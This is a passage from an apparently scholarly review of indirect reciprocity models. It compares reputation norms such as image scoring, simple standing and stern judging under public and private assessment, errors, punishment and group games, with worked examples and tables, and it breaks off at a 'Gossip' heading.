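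### What a good reputation is worth

An exhaustive search can find stable norms but doesn't explain in general why they are stable. It also cannot cover norms that assign reputations with some probability, since there are infinitely many of them. Glynatsi and colleagues instead derived a condition that applies to any assessment rule in this class and any rate of error.

Consider a donor facing a particular recipient. Let g be the amount by which intending to help, rather than refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good reputation. Let v be the long-run payoff advantage of a good reputation over a bad one. Helping is the best choice if

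g × v > c,

and refusing is best if g × v is smaller than c. A norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if its action rule prescribes the best choice in all four combinations of donor and recipient reputations. Checking alternative action rules is enough because a rare newcomer cannot change how the population judges people.

Glynatsi and colleagues calculate v by comparing a good player with a bad one. The good player receives more help, which raises v, but may also give more, which lowers it. They then divide the net benefit by a term that shrinks the longer reputations last.

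For second-order norms with discriminators, v = b. Under these norms, a player's next act as donor replaces the old reputation entirely, so a reputation matters only until then. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so on average they get one turn as recipient before their next turn as donor. A good reputation brings b on that turn and a bad one brings nothing.

The theorem shortens the argument against image scoring to two lines. The gain in reputation from helping a good recipient is g₁, and the gain from helping a bad one is g₂.

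1. Discriminators are stable only if g₁b > c and g₂b < c.
2. Image scoring ignores the recipient, so g₁ = g₂, and both conditions cannot hold.

If all three error rates are 5 per cent, both gains are the 81 percentage points calculated earlier. With b = 3 and c = 1, a donor who helps a bad recipient therefore gives up 1 and gains about 2.4 in expected future help. Discriminators miss this net benefit every time they refuse.

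Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, calculate that under image scoring, unconditional helpers and discriminators settle into a stable mixture with a share c/(gb) of discriminators. With their model's 2 per cent rate of errors in helping and in assessment, this share is about 35 per cent when b = 3 and c = 1. Only discriminators treat good and bad players differently, so a good reputation in this mixture is worth b multiplied by their share. The gain from helping then exactly equals c, so a player who always refuses does as well as anyone else, and selection no longer keeps refusers out.

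### Simple standing and stern judging

Simple standing and stern judging avoid the contradiction because helping a bad recipient does not improve a donor's reputation. It makes no difference under simple standing and harms the donor under stern judging. Both norms therefore discourage help to bad recipients at any benefit-to-cost ratio, and only the condition for good recipients remains:

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μe)(1 − ε)].

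The denominator is g for a good recipient, after errors of assessment (rate μ), implementation (μe) and perception (ε). The two norms have the same rule for judging donors to good recipients, so their thresholds are identical.

| All three error rates | Required b/c |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 1.08 |
| 5% | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.54 |

At b/c = 3, all three rates can reach about 22 per cent before the norms become unstable. Assessment errors do the most harm because each one gives somebody a good or bad reputation they did not earn.

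A norm can meet this condition and still produce little cooperation. Shunning has the same threshold, because under it, too, donors to good recipients are judged in the same way and helping bad recipients earns no reward. But under shunning, discriminators become good after meeting a good recipient and bad after meeting a bad one. If assessment errors are the only errors, they turn good reputations bad at the same rate as they turn bad ones good, so in the long run only half of all players are good, however rare the errors are. With all three error rates at 10 per cent, about 84 per cent of players are good under simple standing and 83 per cent under stern judging.

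Stern judging often did best in simulations. For example, it came out ahead when groups with different norms competed in the 2006 model of Pacheco and colleagues. Its success over simple standing cannot be due to a wider range of conditions for stability, because both norms have the same range. Glynatsi and colleagues propose that stern judging did better because rivals lose more under it. With all errors at 10 per cent, they compared each norm's discriminators with players using each of the 15 other action rules. On average, these rivals fell further behind under stern judging.

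With b = 3, c = 1 and rare errors, an unconditional helper who helps a bad recipient loses 1 under simple standing. Under stern judging, the helper also loses a good reputation worth 3, so the total loss is nearly four times as large. If all errors are at 2 per cent, only about 4 per cent of players are bad under either norm, so unconditional helpers seldom incur these losses. Selection against them under simple standing is therefore weak, and in a finite population they may multiply by chance until refusers can return. Stern judging's harsher penalty for helping bad recipients becomes a disadvantage when observers disagree about who is bad.

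Of the leading eight norms, staying tolerates the most error, more than stern judging does. Bad reputations last longer under staying, which makes good ones worth more. With all error rates at 10 per cent, staying requires a benefit-to-cost ratio of only about 1.31.

### More permissive norms

Under the leading eight, a bad donor who meets a good recipient must help to become good again. Glynatsi and colleagues also recover another 16 norms, the secondary sixteen, under which a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and becomes good anyway. The leading eight and the secondary sixteen are the only norms with fixed judgements that keep almost everyone helping and remain stable as errors become rare.

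The extra leniency makes a good reputation less valuable. A good player still receives b but also loses c as donor, while a bad player does neither, so the value of a good reputation falls from b to b − c. Helping is worthwhile under these norms only if that value exceeds c, which means b > 2c. Win-stay lose-shift has the same threshold in direct reciprocity, for much the same reason. In both cases, the offender misses b once, avoids losing c once and then returns to cooperation.

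Norms can also be permissive by excusing refusals at random. Under generous scoring, observers always approve of help and sometimes approve of refusal. If there are no errors and observers approve of refusal with probability 1 − c/b, the expected loss of reputation from refusing equals the cost of helping. With b = 3 and c = 1, observers would excuse two refusals in three. Every action rule then earns the same payoff, so the norm is not evolutionarily stable. The same probability is the upper limit on forgiveness for generous tit-for-tat, which has the same drawback.

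### Costly punishment

In the models so far, donors punish bad recipients only by withholding help. Some models also let a donor give up α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. If donors punish bad players this way, and the norm still requires bad donors to help good recipients, the value of a good reputation rises from b to b + β, because it brings b and also avoids a loss of β.

Glynatsi and colleagues find six classes of norms that sustain cooperation with this option when errors are rare. All six require good donors to help good recipients.

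| Good donor meets bad recipient | Bad donor meets good recipient | Stable if |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Helps | b > c |
| Punishes | Helps | b + β is above both c and α |
| Refuses | Refuses | b > 2c |
| Punishes | Refuses | b + β is above both 2c and c + α |
| Refuses | Punishes | b > 2c − α |
| Punishes | Punishes | b + β is above both 2c − α and c |

The first and third rows are the leading eight and the secondary sixteen. The last two rows are strange, since a bad donor regains a good reputation by harming somebody good. Glynatsi and colleagues interpret the harm as an apology, because the donor gives up some payoff to inflict it, and cooperation is easier to sustain when the donor gives up more. Mathematically, recovery has to lower the donor's payoff but doesn't have to benefit anyone.

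Norms with punishment can therefore be stable where others are not, but they do not necessarily leave people better off. *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) found few conditions in which punishment improves payoffs. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) explains much of this result by distinguishing between kinds of error.

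Suppose b = 1.5 and c = 1, and punishment lowers the donor's payoff by 0.5 and the recipient's by 4. Observers assign the wrong reputation 20 per cent of the time and make no other errors. Discriminators who only refuse to help bad recipients are unstable, since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, which is less than 1. Discriminators who punish them are stable, since 0.6 × 5.5 = 3.3, which is greater than 1. But errors give a fifth of the players a bad reputation, so a fifth of encounters end in punishment. Each punishment lowers the pair's combined payoff by 4.5, while each of the other encounters raises it by 0.5. The average encounter therefore lowers it by 0.5, and everyone would do better if nobody ever helped or punished.

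Now suppose that assessments are correct but observers mistake 40 per cent of refusals for help. The incentives are the same as before, so again only punishment makes helping stable. But now everyone helps and nobody gets a bad reputation by mistake, so donors almost never have to punish, and each encounter brings the full gain of 0.5. Kim and Murase conclude that punishment is useful against errors that let refusers escape notice, but counterproductive when errors give cooperative players bad reputations, as assessment and implementation errors both do.

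### Unseen acts and unknown people

Kim and Murase also examine what happens when information is missing rather than wrong. Unobserved acts do not change the conditions for stability if they leave the donor's old reputation in place, even though they might be expected to weaken cooperation because a donor who refuses to help can keep a good reputation.

If observers see half of all acts, a donor's decision is half as likely to affect their reputation. But each new reputation lasts twice as long on average, so a good one is worth 2b instead of b. The two changes cancel exactly, as they do at any other rate of observation and under third-order norms.

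The result assumes that players stay long enough for these averages to matter. Someone with a bad reputation who expects to leave soon may see no point in earning a good one if observers rarely watch. The result also requires public assessment, since observers who miss different acts can come to disagree about the same player.

Unknown reputations have a much larger effect. Suppose donors and observers can identify a recipient as good or bad only with probability q, and otherwise all regard the recipient as unknown. Full cooperation then requires donors to help unknown recipients. A player with a bad reputation loses the benefit b only when the donor can identify the reputation as bad, so a good reputation is worth only qb. Helping is therefore worthwhile if qb > c. This is Nowak and Sigmund's earlier condition, although here observers may also not know the recipient's reputation. If donors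 punish bad recipients, q(b + β) must exceed both c and α. Kim and Murase compare the successful strategy, which helps unknown recipients and punishes those known to be bad, to the presumption of innocence.

Under shunning, more players can have good reputations when some recipients' reputations are unknown. A bad donor can regain a good reputation only by helping a recipient whom others do not regard as bad, and unknown recipients provide more such opportunities. With assessment errors of 2 per cent, half of the players are good if everybody's reputation is known. If a tenth of recipients are unknown, and helping them earns a good reputation, the share of good players rises to about 85 per cent.

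The donor may also know a recipient's reputation when the observer does not. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* compares two ways for the observer to judge such cases. Under suspicious norms, the observer approves of helping an unknown recipient and disapproves of refusing. Under trustful norms, the observer approves of either act. Three of the four suspicious norms sustain cooperation with less knowledge than trustful norms need, but trustful norms waste less help because observers do not condemn donors for justified refusals. Under trustful norms, a refusal has consequences only if the observer knows the recipient's reputation and a later donor knows the refuser's. When errors are rare, cooperation therefore requires q² to exceed c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, people must know about 58 per cent of reputations, compared with 33 per cent under the three suspicious norms.

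### Groups with one bad member

In a group, a single act can benefit both good and bad people. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* models this with a three-player game in which each player may pay 1 into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor R, between 1 and 3, and all three players share it equally. A contributor gets back only R/3 from their payment of 1, so a player earns more in a single round by not contributing.

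With R = 2 and error rates of 2 per cent, 656 combinations of a norm and an action rule are stable and involve some cooperation. The best 128 achieve more than 91 per cent of the highest possible payoff. They are the only ones that remain when R falls to 1.1, and 24 of them remain at 1.02. These combinations share the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute when both co-players are good, and a good player does not contribute when exactly one is bad. Observers approve of both responses and disapprove of refusing to contribute among good co-players.

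It might seem more natural to stop helping only when all the others are bad. But when most people are good, a bad player usually shares a group with two good ones, and each of them sees one good and one bad co-player. If they contributed anyway, the bad player would hardly ever suffer for being bad. Groups with two bad members are so rare that norms can treat them in almost any way, which accounts for the large number of successful norms. (Two language models that judged acts in this game applied the rule only in a minority of cases.)

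The rule also withholds help from good players who share a group with a bad one. If 4 per cent of players are bad, about 88 per cent of three-player groups contain only good players, compared with 66 per cent of ten-player groups. The results cover groups of three and four, and in much larger groups the rule's strictness would probably prevent a lot of cooperation.

Good reputations can also collapse in the group game, which does not happen in the pairwise game. In pairs, the share of good players settles at the same level wherever it starts. In groups, 12 of the 128 successful combinations have a tipping point in that share, above which most players end up good and below which almost everyone ends up bad.

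This is because these norms make it hard for bad players to recover when few people are good. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bad player becomes good only by contributing in a group with two good co-players, and that observers' only error is to withhold 5 per cent of deserved good reputations. If a share h of the population is good, a bad player has two good co-players with probability h². In each round, a share 0.95(1 − h)h² of the population becomes good and a share 0.05h becomes bad. These flows balance when h is about 94 per cent and again when it is about 6 per cent. If h starts above the lower level, it settles at the higher one, but if it starts below, good reputations die out because bad players too rarely meet two good co-players.

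In a pair, a bad player needs to meet only one good recipient to become good. If h is the share of players who are good, a share 0.95(1 − h)h of all players turns from bad to good in each round. This exceeds the share that turns from good to bad, 0.05h, even when h is tiny, so a few good players are enough to start a recovery.

A group that has collapsed may stay collapsed even if its members become more reliable. Under the strictest of the twelve combinations, the collapse persists even when contributors almost never fail by accident. Norms can prevent this by letting players with bad reputations regain good ones when few players have them. Mistakes in people's favour also help. The tipping point disappears if observers wrongly assign bad reputations not much more often than they wrongly assign good ones. In the simplified calculation, observers need to give an undeserved good reputation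 to only one bad player in a thousand.

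## Models in which each observer judges privately

Under public assessment, people always agree, though they may all be wrong. The models in this section allow them to disagree. In most of these models, everyone still sees every act and follows the same norm, but cooperation can break down because people may disagree about whether an act was justified.

### The image matrix

If everyone shares one opinion of each person, a single list records all the reputations in a population. Private opinions require a table, called the image matrix, with a row for each observer and a column for each person observed. The entry in Anna's row and Ben's column is Anna's opinion of Ben. For a hundred people, the matrix has 10,000 entries, including their opinions of themselves.

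Agreement appears as vertical stripes in a picture of the matrix, because a person whom everybody thinks good has a column of a single colour. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, simulated 100 people who all saw every act but made errors in a tenth of their actions and a tenth of their judgements. Stripes appeared under simple standing and image scoring, but not under stern judging.

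Image scoring produces stripes because observers ignore the recipient's reputation when they judge the donor. Two observers of the same act disagree only if one of them makes an error, and they normally agree again after the donor's next act. Under a second-order norm, observers who disagree about the recipient may then disagree about the donor as well.

### One mistake among three people

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara are all stern judges and start out thinking well of one another. The first two steps below follow an example in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, by Yuma Fujimoto and Hisashi Ohtsuki.

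1. Ben helps Anna. Anna and Ben judge him good, but Clara mistakenly judges him bad.
2. Clara meets Ben as donor and refuses to help. She considers this justified. Anna and Ben think Ben is good, so they judge Clara bad.
3. Anna meets Clara as donor and refuses to help. Anna and Ben approve. Clara thinks she herself is good, so she judges Anna bad.

The image matrix now looks like this:

| | Opinion of Anna | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Clara |
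|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | good | good | bad |
| **Ben** | good | good | bad |
| **Clara** | bad | bad | good |

They now disagree about all three people, although everyone saw every act and Clara made the only mistake. Without a further mistake, the split is permanent. Anna and Ben go on helping each other, which Clara counts as helping bad people, and each side considers the other's refusals unjustified. Under public assessment, all three would have thought Ben bad after the first step. Everyone would then have considered Clara's refusal justified, and Ben would have regained a good reputation at his next turn as donor.

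In a large population, new mistakes keep occurring and opinions end up random. Under stern judging, errors aside, two observers agree about a donor after an act only if they agreed about the recipient before it. Let D be the chance that two people disagree about a third, and let x be the chance that exactly one of two observers makes an assessment error, which is 2μ(1 − μ). Two observers reach different verdicts if they disagreed about the recipient and their errors don't cancel this out, or if they agreed and exactly one of them makes an error. In the long run, therefore,

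D = (1 − x)D + x(1 − D).

For any nonzero μ, however small, the only solution is D = 1/2. Half of all opinions are then good, because a donor who follows the norm looks good to an observer when the two agree about the recipient.

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, proved this result for a more general model, in which donors may accidentally fail to help and observers may miss some acts. Either assessment errors or missed acts alone are enough to lower the share of good opinions to one half. If neither occurs, the share is 1/(1 + μe), where μe is the fraction of intended help that donors fail to carry out. When that fraction is 5 per cent, the share is about 95 per cent.

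They also simulated a group of 100 people in which 99 per cent saw each act and 1 per cent of judgements were wrong. The matrix still had clear stripes after 50 acts, but it was disordered after 5,000, or about 50 per person. Fewer errors would only have delayed the disorder, much as they delay feuds between tit-for-tat players.

Once opinions are random, a good reputation no longer depends on behaviour. A player who always refuses looks good to the half of observers who think the recipient is bad, and a player who always helps looks good to the other half, so everyone receives help half the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, a stern judge earns an average of 1 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, while a player who always refuses earns 1.5. Raising b doesn't close this gap, because both players receive b equally often and only the stern judge loses c by helping.

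### The leading eight against helpers and refusers

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated the leading eight norms under private assessment. They found that most of them fail to evolve and that the others do not sustain full cooperation. Schmid and colleagues later used this model as the baseline for their work on generosity and reported results for each norm.

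Each simulation had 50 players, who could adopt one of the leading eight norms, always help or always refuse. With b = 5 and c = 1, the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. Each observer had a 90 per cent chance of seeing an act and mistook help for refusal, or refusal for help, 5 per cent of the time. Players interacted until their average opinions of one another had settled. One player at a time then compared payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and was more likely to copy a role model who had earned more. Players also tried strategies at random, but so rarely that each new strategy either took over or died out before the next one appeared.

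Standing (L1) was in use 30 per cent of the time, unconditional help 4 per cent and unconditional refusal 66 per cent. The population moved from the norm to unconditional help, then to refusal and occasionally back to the norm, the same cycle seen with image scoring. With staying (L7), the population went through this cycle too, and the norm was in use 24 per cent of the time. Only consistent standing (L2) was in use more than 50 per cent of the time. With the other five norms, including simple standing and stern judging, cooperation did not evolve.

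Four of the five failures probably result from how a norm spreads among refusers. Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, refusing a bad recipient makes even a bad donor good. When everybody refuses, a player's standing therefore depends on whether the last person they refused looked good or bad. About half the refusers look good at any time, and a newcomer who follows one of these norms keeps helping them without getting help in return. Under the other four norms, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so newcomers soon learn whom not to help. Judging (L8) has this advantage too, but its followers fail to recognize one another as good.

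Schmid and colleagues also measured how far mistakes spread when a third of players follow the standing norm, a third always help and a third always refuse. Followers of standing judged one another bad 11.6 per cent of the time, more than twice the 5 per cent rate of perception errors. Much of the excess comes from disagreements that earlier errors caused.

### All sixteen second-order norms

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki studied whether each of the 16 second-order norms can resist people who judge by a different norm, which a contest with unconditional helpers and refusers doesn't show. In their model, everyone sees every act and helps those they personally consider good, so players differ only in how they judge. They made each norm common in turn and calculated whether each of the other 15 would earn more when rare. They focused on assessment errors because small rates of implementation error did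 not change the pattern.

Only three norms can be stable, and two of them support almost no cooperation. Universal condemnation, which judges everyone bad whatever they do, is stable at any benefit-to-cost ratio, but its followers help only by mistake. Shunning is stable in a narrow range of ratios, between about 5.96 and 6.43 when 10 per cent of assessments are wrong. As errors become rare, the rate of help under shunning falls to about the error rate.

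The third is simple standing, which is stable for ratios between 1.92 and 4.38 when the error rate is 10 per cent. Its followers help about 82 per cent of the time. At lower ratios image scorers invade because they help a little less often, and at higher ratios players who judge everyone good invade.

Stern judging is never stable when observers judge privately. Disagreements spread until opinions are random, so rare players who condemn everyone receive as much help as the stern judges around them and give much less. Three other norms also produce random opinions and fail in the same way. Disagreement doesn't spread under image scoring, but that norm is unstable too. With an error rate of 10 per cent, players who condemn everyone invade it when b/c is below 1.25, and players who judge everyone good invade it when b/c is above 1.25.

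Simple standing succeeds because a single act of help can end a disagreement. If Anna, Ben and Clara follow simple standing, the three steps described earlier produce the same split, because this norm also condemns refusing somebody good. But suppose Ben now helps Anna again. Clara thinks Anna is bad, but under simple standing a donor who helps a bad recipient is good, so Clara now thinks Ben is good. When she next meets him she helps him, and Anna and Ben then think well of her. Under stern judging, Clara would have condemned Ben for helping Anna.

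Under simple standing, observers' disagreement about one person can spread to another only through a refusal to help, and most acts are help when errors are rare. With an error rate of 1 per cent, about 98 per cent of people have a good reputation with 99 per cent of observers. Another 1 per cent have a good reputation with slightly fewer observers. The remaining 1 per cent look bad to nearly everyone, usually because they have just refused to help somebody whom only they thought bad.

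### Two kinds of lenient rival

The highest b/c at which simple standing is stable depends on the rival. In the study of 16 norms, the most lenient rival intends to judge everyone good but makes the same assessment errors as everyone else, so with 10 per cent errors this player refuses a tenth of recipients by mistake. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) considers rivals who ignore reputations and either always help or always refuse. It proves that when assessment errors are rare and donors always do what they intend, simple standing resists both rivals only if b/c is between 1 and 2.

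The upper limit of 2 on b/c comes from comparing an unconditional helper's losses and gains with those of a follower of simple standing. If the error rate e is small, the follower refuses to help a fraction of about 2e of recipients. Half of these look bad to nearly everyone, so refusing them doesn't harm the donor's reputation. The other half look good to everyone else, but the donor has misjudged them. Refusing one of them saves c but loses the donor a good reputation, which is worth b. An unconditional helper gives up c in both cases and avoids losing b in the second. The helper therefore gives up 2c for every b gained, whatever the exact error rate, and does better than a follower of simple standing if b/c is above 2.

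A player who judges everyone good but makes errors has no such advantage, because this player also refuses good people by mistake and loses reputation for it. The small remaining advantage comes from cases in which one error leads to another, and these become much less common as errors become rare. Calculating both limits for simple standing from Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's equations, without implementation errors, gives:

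| Assessment errors | Unconditional helpers invade if b/c is above | Players who judge everyone good invade if b/c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 26 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The two analyses are therefore consistent. With 10 per cent errors and b/c = 3, simple standing is stable against other ways of judging but not against unconditional helpers. Image scorers invade when b/c is below 1.92, so simple standing resists every rival considered so far only when b/c is between about 1.9 and 2.2. Under public assessment, however, it resists unconditional helpers at any ratio, because everyone shares a donor's mistaken opinion and so considers the donor's refusal to help justified.

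The unconditional helper's advantage can be very small. With b = 3, c = 1 and 1 per cent errors, the helper earns 1.97 over one turn in each role, compared with 1.96 for the others. Neither analysis covers what happens after helpers start to spread. In the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, refusers tended to spread next.

Those simulations seem to contradict the finding that simple standing can be stable. In the study of 16 norms, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to method, since they tested whether a rare rival earns more in a very large population, while Hilbe and colleagues measured how often a norm takes over a small population by selection and chance. The limit of 2 may also explain the difference, because the baseline simulations used b/c = 5 and included unconditional helpers, who can invade simple standing at that ratio even in a very large population.

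#### Judging help to bad recipients

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki show that how the leading eight norms fare depends largely on how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. If observers approve, disagreements about the recipient don't spread to the donor, but unconditional helpers also keep their good reputations. If observers disapprove, unconditional helpers can lose those reputations, but observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor.

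L2 and L5 are a compromise. Under these norms, observers judge a good donor bad for helping a bad recipient, but judge a bad donor good for doing the same. A bad donor can therefore regain a good reputation by helping anyone, even if observers disagree about the recipient. This limits the harm from such disagreements, and people still help about 80 per cent of the time when errors are rare. The last two columns of the table combine this analysis with the baseline simulations of Schmid and colleagues.

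| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Rate of help with rare errors | In use when competing with helpers and refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | bad | nearly 100% | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | bad | about 80% | over 50% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | nearly 100% | cooperation fails |
| L4 | good | good | nearly 100% | cooperation fails |
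| L5 | bad | good | about 80% | cooperation fails |
| L6, stern judging | bad | good | 50% | cooperation fails |
| L7, staying | good | bad | nearly 100% | 24% |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | below 50% | cooperation fails |

Consistent standing is the only norm that combines three properties: it can detect unconditional helpers, it does not let refusers recover by refusing one another, and it limits disagreement. However, when everyone follows the norm, players help less than under standing or simple standing. The limit of 2 applies to L1, L3, L4 and L7, while L2 and L5 remain stable over a wider range of b/c ratios. Players who always refuse invade stern judging at any ratio, and they invade judging unless b/c is above roughly 5 to 10.

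### Repairs without communication

If observers could compare opinions, they could settle disagreements directly. Several models instead change how individuals act or judge.

#### Generosity

Forgiveness helps tit-for-tat players end cycles of retaliation, so it might help here too. Schmid and colleagues tested generosity in helping (action generosity) and in judging (assessment generosity). They gave followers of standing a 5 per cent chance of one or the other, in the same mixture with unconditional helpers and refusers.

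| With 5% perception errors | Followers think one another bad | Followers think refusers good |
|---|---|---|
| No generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Action generosity | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Assessment generosity | 12.5% | 13.9% |

Assessment generosity made followers think worse of one another. Suppose Clara privately excuses a man who refused to help, but Anna still thinks he is bad. When Anna refuses to help him, Clara thinks Anna has refused a good person and judges her bad. Clara's leniency has the same effect as an error. Even without perception errors, assessment generosity led followers to think one another bad 4.1 per cent of the time.

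Action generosity doesn't create such disagreements, because everyone watching can see the help. But it still helps refusers. In the evolutionary simulations, it raised the share of refusers from 65.8 to 67 per cent when the norm was standing, while assessment generosity raised it to 78.6 per cent. Staying was the only norm to benefit. Its share rose from 24.3 to 27.4 per cent with action generosity, but refusers were still the most common type.

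Generous tit-for-tat players lose only the payoff they give up to help. Under the leading eight, a generous donor may also lose reputation with observers who think the help was wrong. A population in which everyone is generous can do better, but a norm's followers must first compete with refusers.

#### Graded reputations

A single error does less damage if it lowers a reputation slightly instead of changing it from good to bad. Lee and colleagues modelled reputations and amounts of help that can take any value from 0 to 1. In their model, a donor's reputation falls by A for each unit of help withheld, and donors withhold B units of help for each unit of reputation a recipient has lost. If a small error lowers Ben's reputation, donors withhold a little help from him and each lose AB times as much reputation as he did. The damage therefore fades if AB is less than 1.

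This assumes that observers fully approve of generous help to somebody whose reputation is slightly damaged. If they instead rate the donor lower for it, the disagreement increases further. When Lee and colleagues extend the leading eight to graded reputations, A and B are both exactly 1. Small disagreements then neither grow nor fade, to a first approximation, under the four norms that approve of helping people with bad reputations. They grow under the other four, including stern judging.

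Milder reactions also weaken the incentive to help. A player who gives slightly less than everyone else saves c and loses ABb for each unit withheld, so cooperation requires b/c to exceed 1/(AB). If A and B are both 0.9, errors shrink by about a fifth each time they are passed on, and the required ratio is 1.23. Lee and colleagues derive this condition for a population that starts with perfect reputations and faces only rivals whose norm is very close to its own. Unconditional helpers and refusers are not that close, so the condition leaves open whether graded reputations would keep them out. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* also argues for more nuanced opinions when information is private and noisy.

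#### Taking the donor's point of view

In the three-person example, the trouble spread because Anna judged Clara's refusal by Anna's own opinion of Ben. If she had used Clara's opinion of him, she would have seen the refusal as justified. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) calls judging from the other person's perspective empathy, and finds that it tends to increase cooperation by reducing unjustified refusals. The norms that earlier research had rated best for society need high levels of empathy, while different norms do best in populations without it.

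Empathy can have a large effect under stern judging. Suppose that everyone sees every act, donors always do what they intend and 1 per cent of assessments are wrong. Without empathy, half of all opinions are good. If observers take the donor's point of view half the time, about 96 per cent are good, by the same kind of calculation as before.

But observers then have to know what the donor thought of the recipient, and they cannot infer it from the act alone. If they took every refusal as a sign that the donor thought the recipient bad, they would excuse all refusals, and a player who never helped anyone would keep a good reputation. A refuser who can misrepresent their opinions could also keep a good reputation, so empathy protects cooperation only when observers have an independent way to learn what donors believe.

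## Models of how much agreement is enough

Stern judging does very well when everyone shares one opinion of each person and fails completely when observers judge privately. Most real groups fall between these cases, since people see some of the same events and talk about others. Murase and Hilbe place models of shared and private opinion on a single scale, so that one can calculate how much agreement a norm requires.

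The scale measures agreement by how far hG exceeds h, where h is the share of all opinions that are favourable and hG is the chance that a second observer shares a first observer's good opinion of someone. If the two are equal, opinions are independent.

### Why independent opinions cannot support a stable norm

If only one randomly chosen person sees each act in a large population, Anna's and Clara's opinions of Ben come from different acts, and neither opinion helps predict the other.

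Anna is now the donor and Ben the recipient, while Clara watches. Clara will judge Anna by what Anna does and by her own opinion of Ben. The chance that Clara thinks Ben good is h, whether Anna thinks him good or bad. Helping him therefore raises Anna's chance of a good reputation by hg₁ + (1 − h)g₂ in both cases, where g₁ and g₂ are again the gains from helping a good and a bad recipient. Anna does best to help everyone if this amount multiplied by b exceeds c, and to help no one if the product is less than c. In either case, discriminators, who help only some recipients, earn less than players who follow the better of these two rules.

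Under simple standing with 2 per cent assessment errors, 87.5 per cent of opinions are favourable. Helping raises the chance of a good reputation by 0.875 × 0.96, or 84 percentage points. With b = 3 and c = 1, each act of help lowers the donor's payoff by 1 but brings in about 2.5. Followers of the norm refuse one recipient in eight and so miss that gain. Over one turn in each role they earn 1.75, while an unconditional helper earns 1.94. Under stern judging, refusers win because helping does not improve a donor's reputation, as the previous section showed.

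The one exception is a norm such as generous scoring, under which the expected gain from helping equals c exactly, but newcomers can then spread by random drift. Mixtures of norms may not avoid the problem either. Earlier models found that followers of simple standing can coexist with unconditional helpers and that this mixture keeps out refusers. But Murase and Hilbe point out that a discriminator's choices look random to an observer who forms opinions independently. In their simulations, a player who ignored reputations and helped at random 87.5 per cent of the time earned exactly as much as the surrounding followers of simple standing. When everyone watched the same acts, the random helper earned less.

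The proof also covers reputations with more than two grades, norms that consider the donor's past, and norms that update the recipient's reputation along with the donor's, so more refined judgements can't replace agreement. Cooperation might still survive with independent opinions if something else supports it, such as a population divided into groups.

### The threshold for stern judging

Once opinions are correlated, Anna's own view of Ben helps her predict Clara's. If Anna thinks Ben good, Clara agrees with probability hG, and helping him pays if

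b[hG g₁ + (1 − hG)g₂] > c.

A discriminating norm is stable against other action rules if two conditions hold. When Anna thinks Ben is bad, Clara must be less likely to think he is good, and Anna must do better by refusing to help Ben than by helping him.

Under stern judging, a donor loses as much by helping a bad recipient as she gains by helping a good one. With assessment errors at rate μ, g₁ is 1 − 2μ and g₂ is −(1 − 2μ). The condition for helping becomes b(1 − 2μ)(2hG − 1) > c, which rearranges to

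hG > ½[1 + c/(b(1 − 2μ))].

The condition for refusing always holds, because an observer shares Anna's bad opinion of a recipient at least half the time. If hG is one half, Anna cannot use her good opinion of Ben to predict how Clara will judge her for helping him, so hG must exceed one half by enough to make helping worth its cost. With 2 per cent errors, hG must exceed about 0.60 when b/c is 5, 0.67 when it is 3 and 0.76 when it is 2.

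Stern judging never reaches these levels on its own. Even if everyone watches every act, observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor, and hG settles at 0.5. Simple standing produces an hG of about 0.98 under the same conditions.

Simple standing produces a lot of agreement, but it also needs much more than stern judging does. Under simple standing, helping a bad recipient does not harm a donor's reputation. Refusing recipients she thinks bad is therefore better for her than helping everyone only if observers very rarely think those recipients good. From Murase and Hilbe's equations, the required hG is about 0.978 when b/c is 2, 0.989 when it is 3 and 0.995 when it is 5. The 0.98 that simple standing produces is enough only up to a ratio of about 2, which is the limit Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found by a different method. As help becomes more valuable, simple standing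 needs more agreement because it has to keep out unconditional helpers, while stern judging needs less because it has to keep out refusers.

A norm between the two may do better than either. Murase and Hilbe simulated observers who, half the time, approve when someone helps a bad recipient. With 100 players who all watched every act, about 90 per cent of opinions were favourable, and the norm was stable over a wide range of ratios. The range shrank as fewer players saw each act and disappeared when each act had a single observer.

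These conditions test a norm only against people who act differently. Murase and Hilbe note that newcomers who *judge* differently might still invade, particularly if their way of judging brings more agreement. A stable norm also won't necessarily become common in the first place. In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) let all 2,080 distinct third-order norms compete in populations of 50 where everyone watched every act. Cooperation rarely lasted, and simple standing again failed to spread among refusers. Cooperation evolved reliably only when the population was divided into separate groups, where standing (L1) was the most successful norm.

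### Gossip

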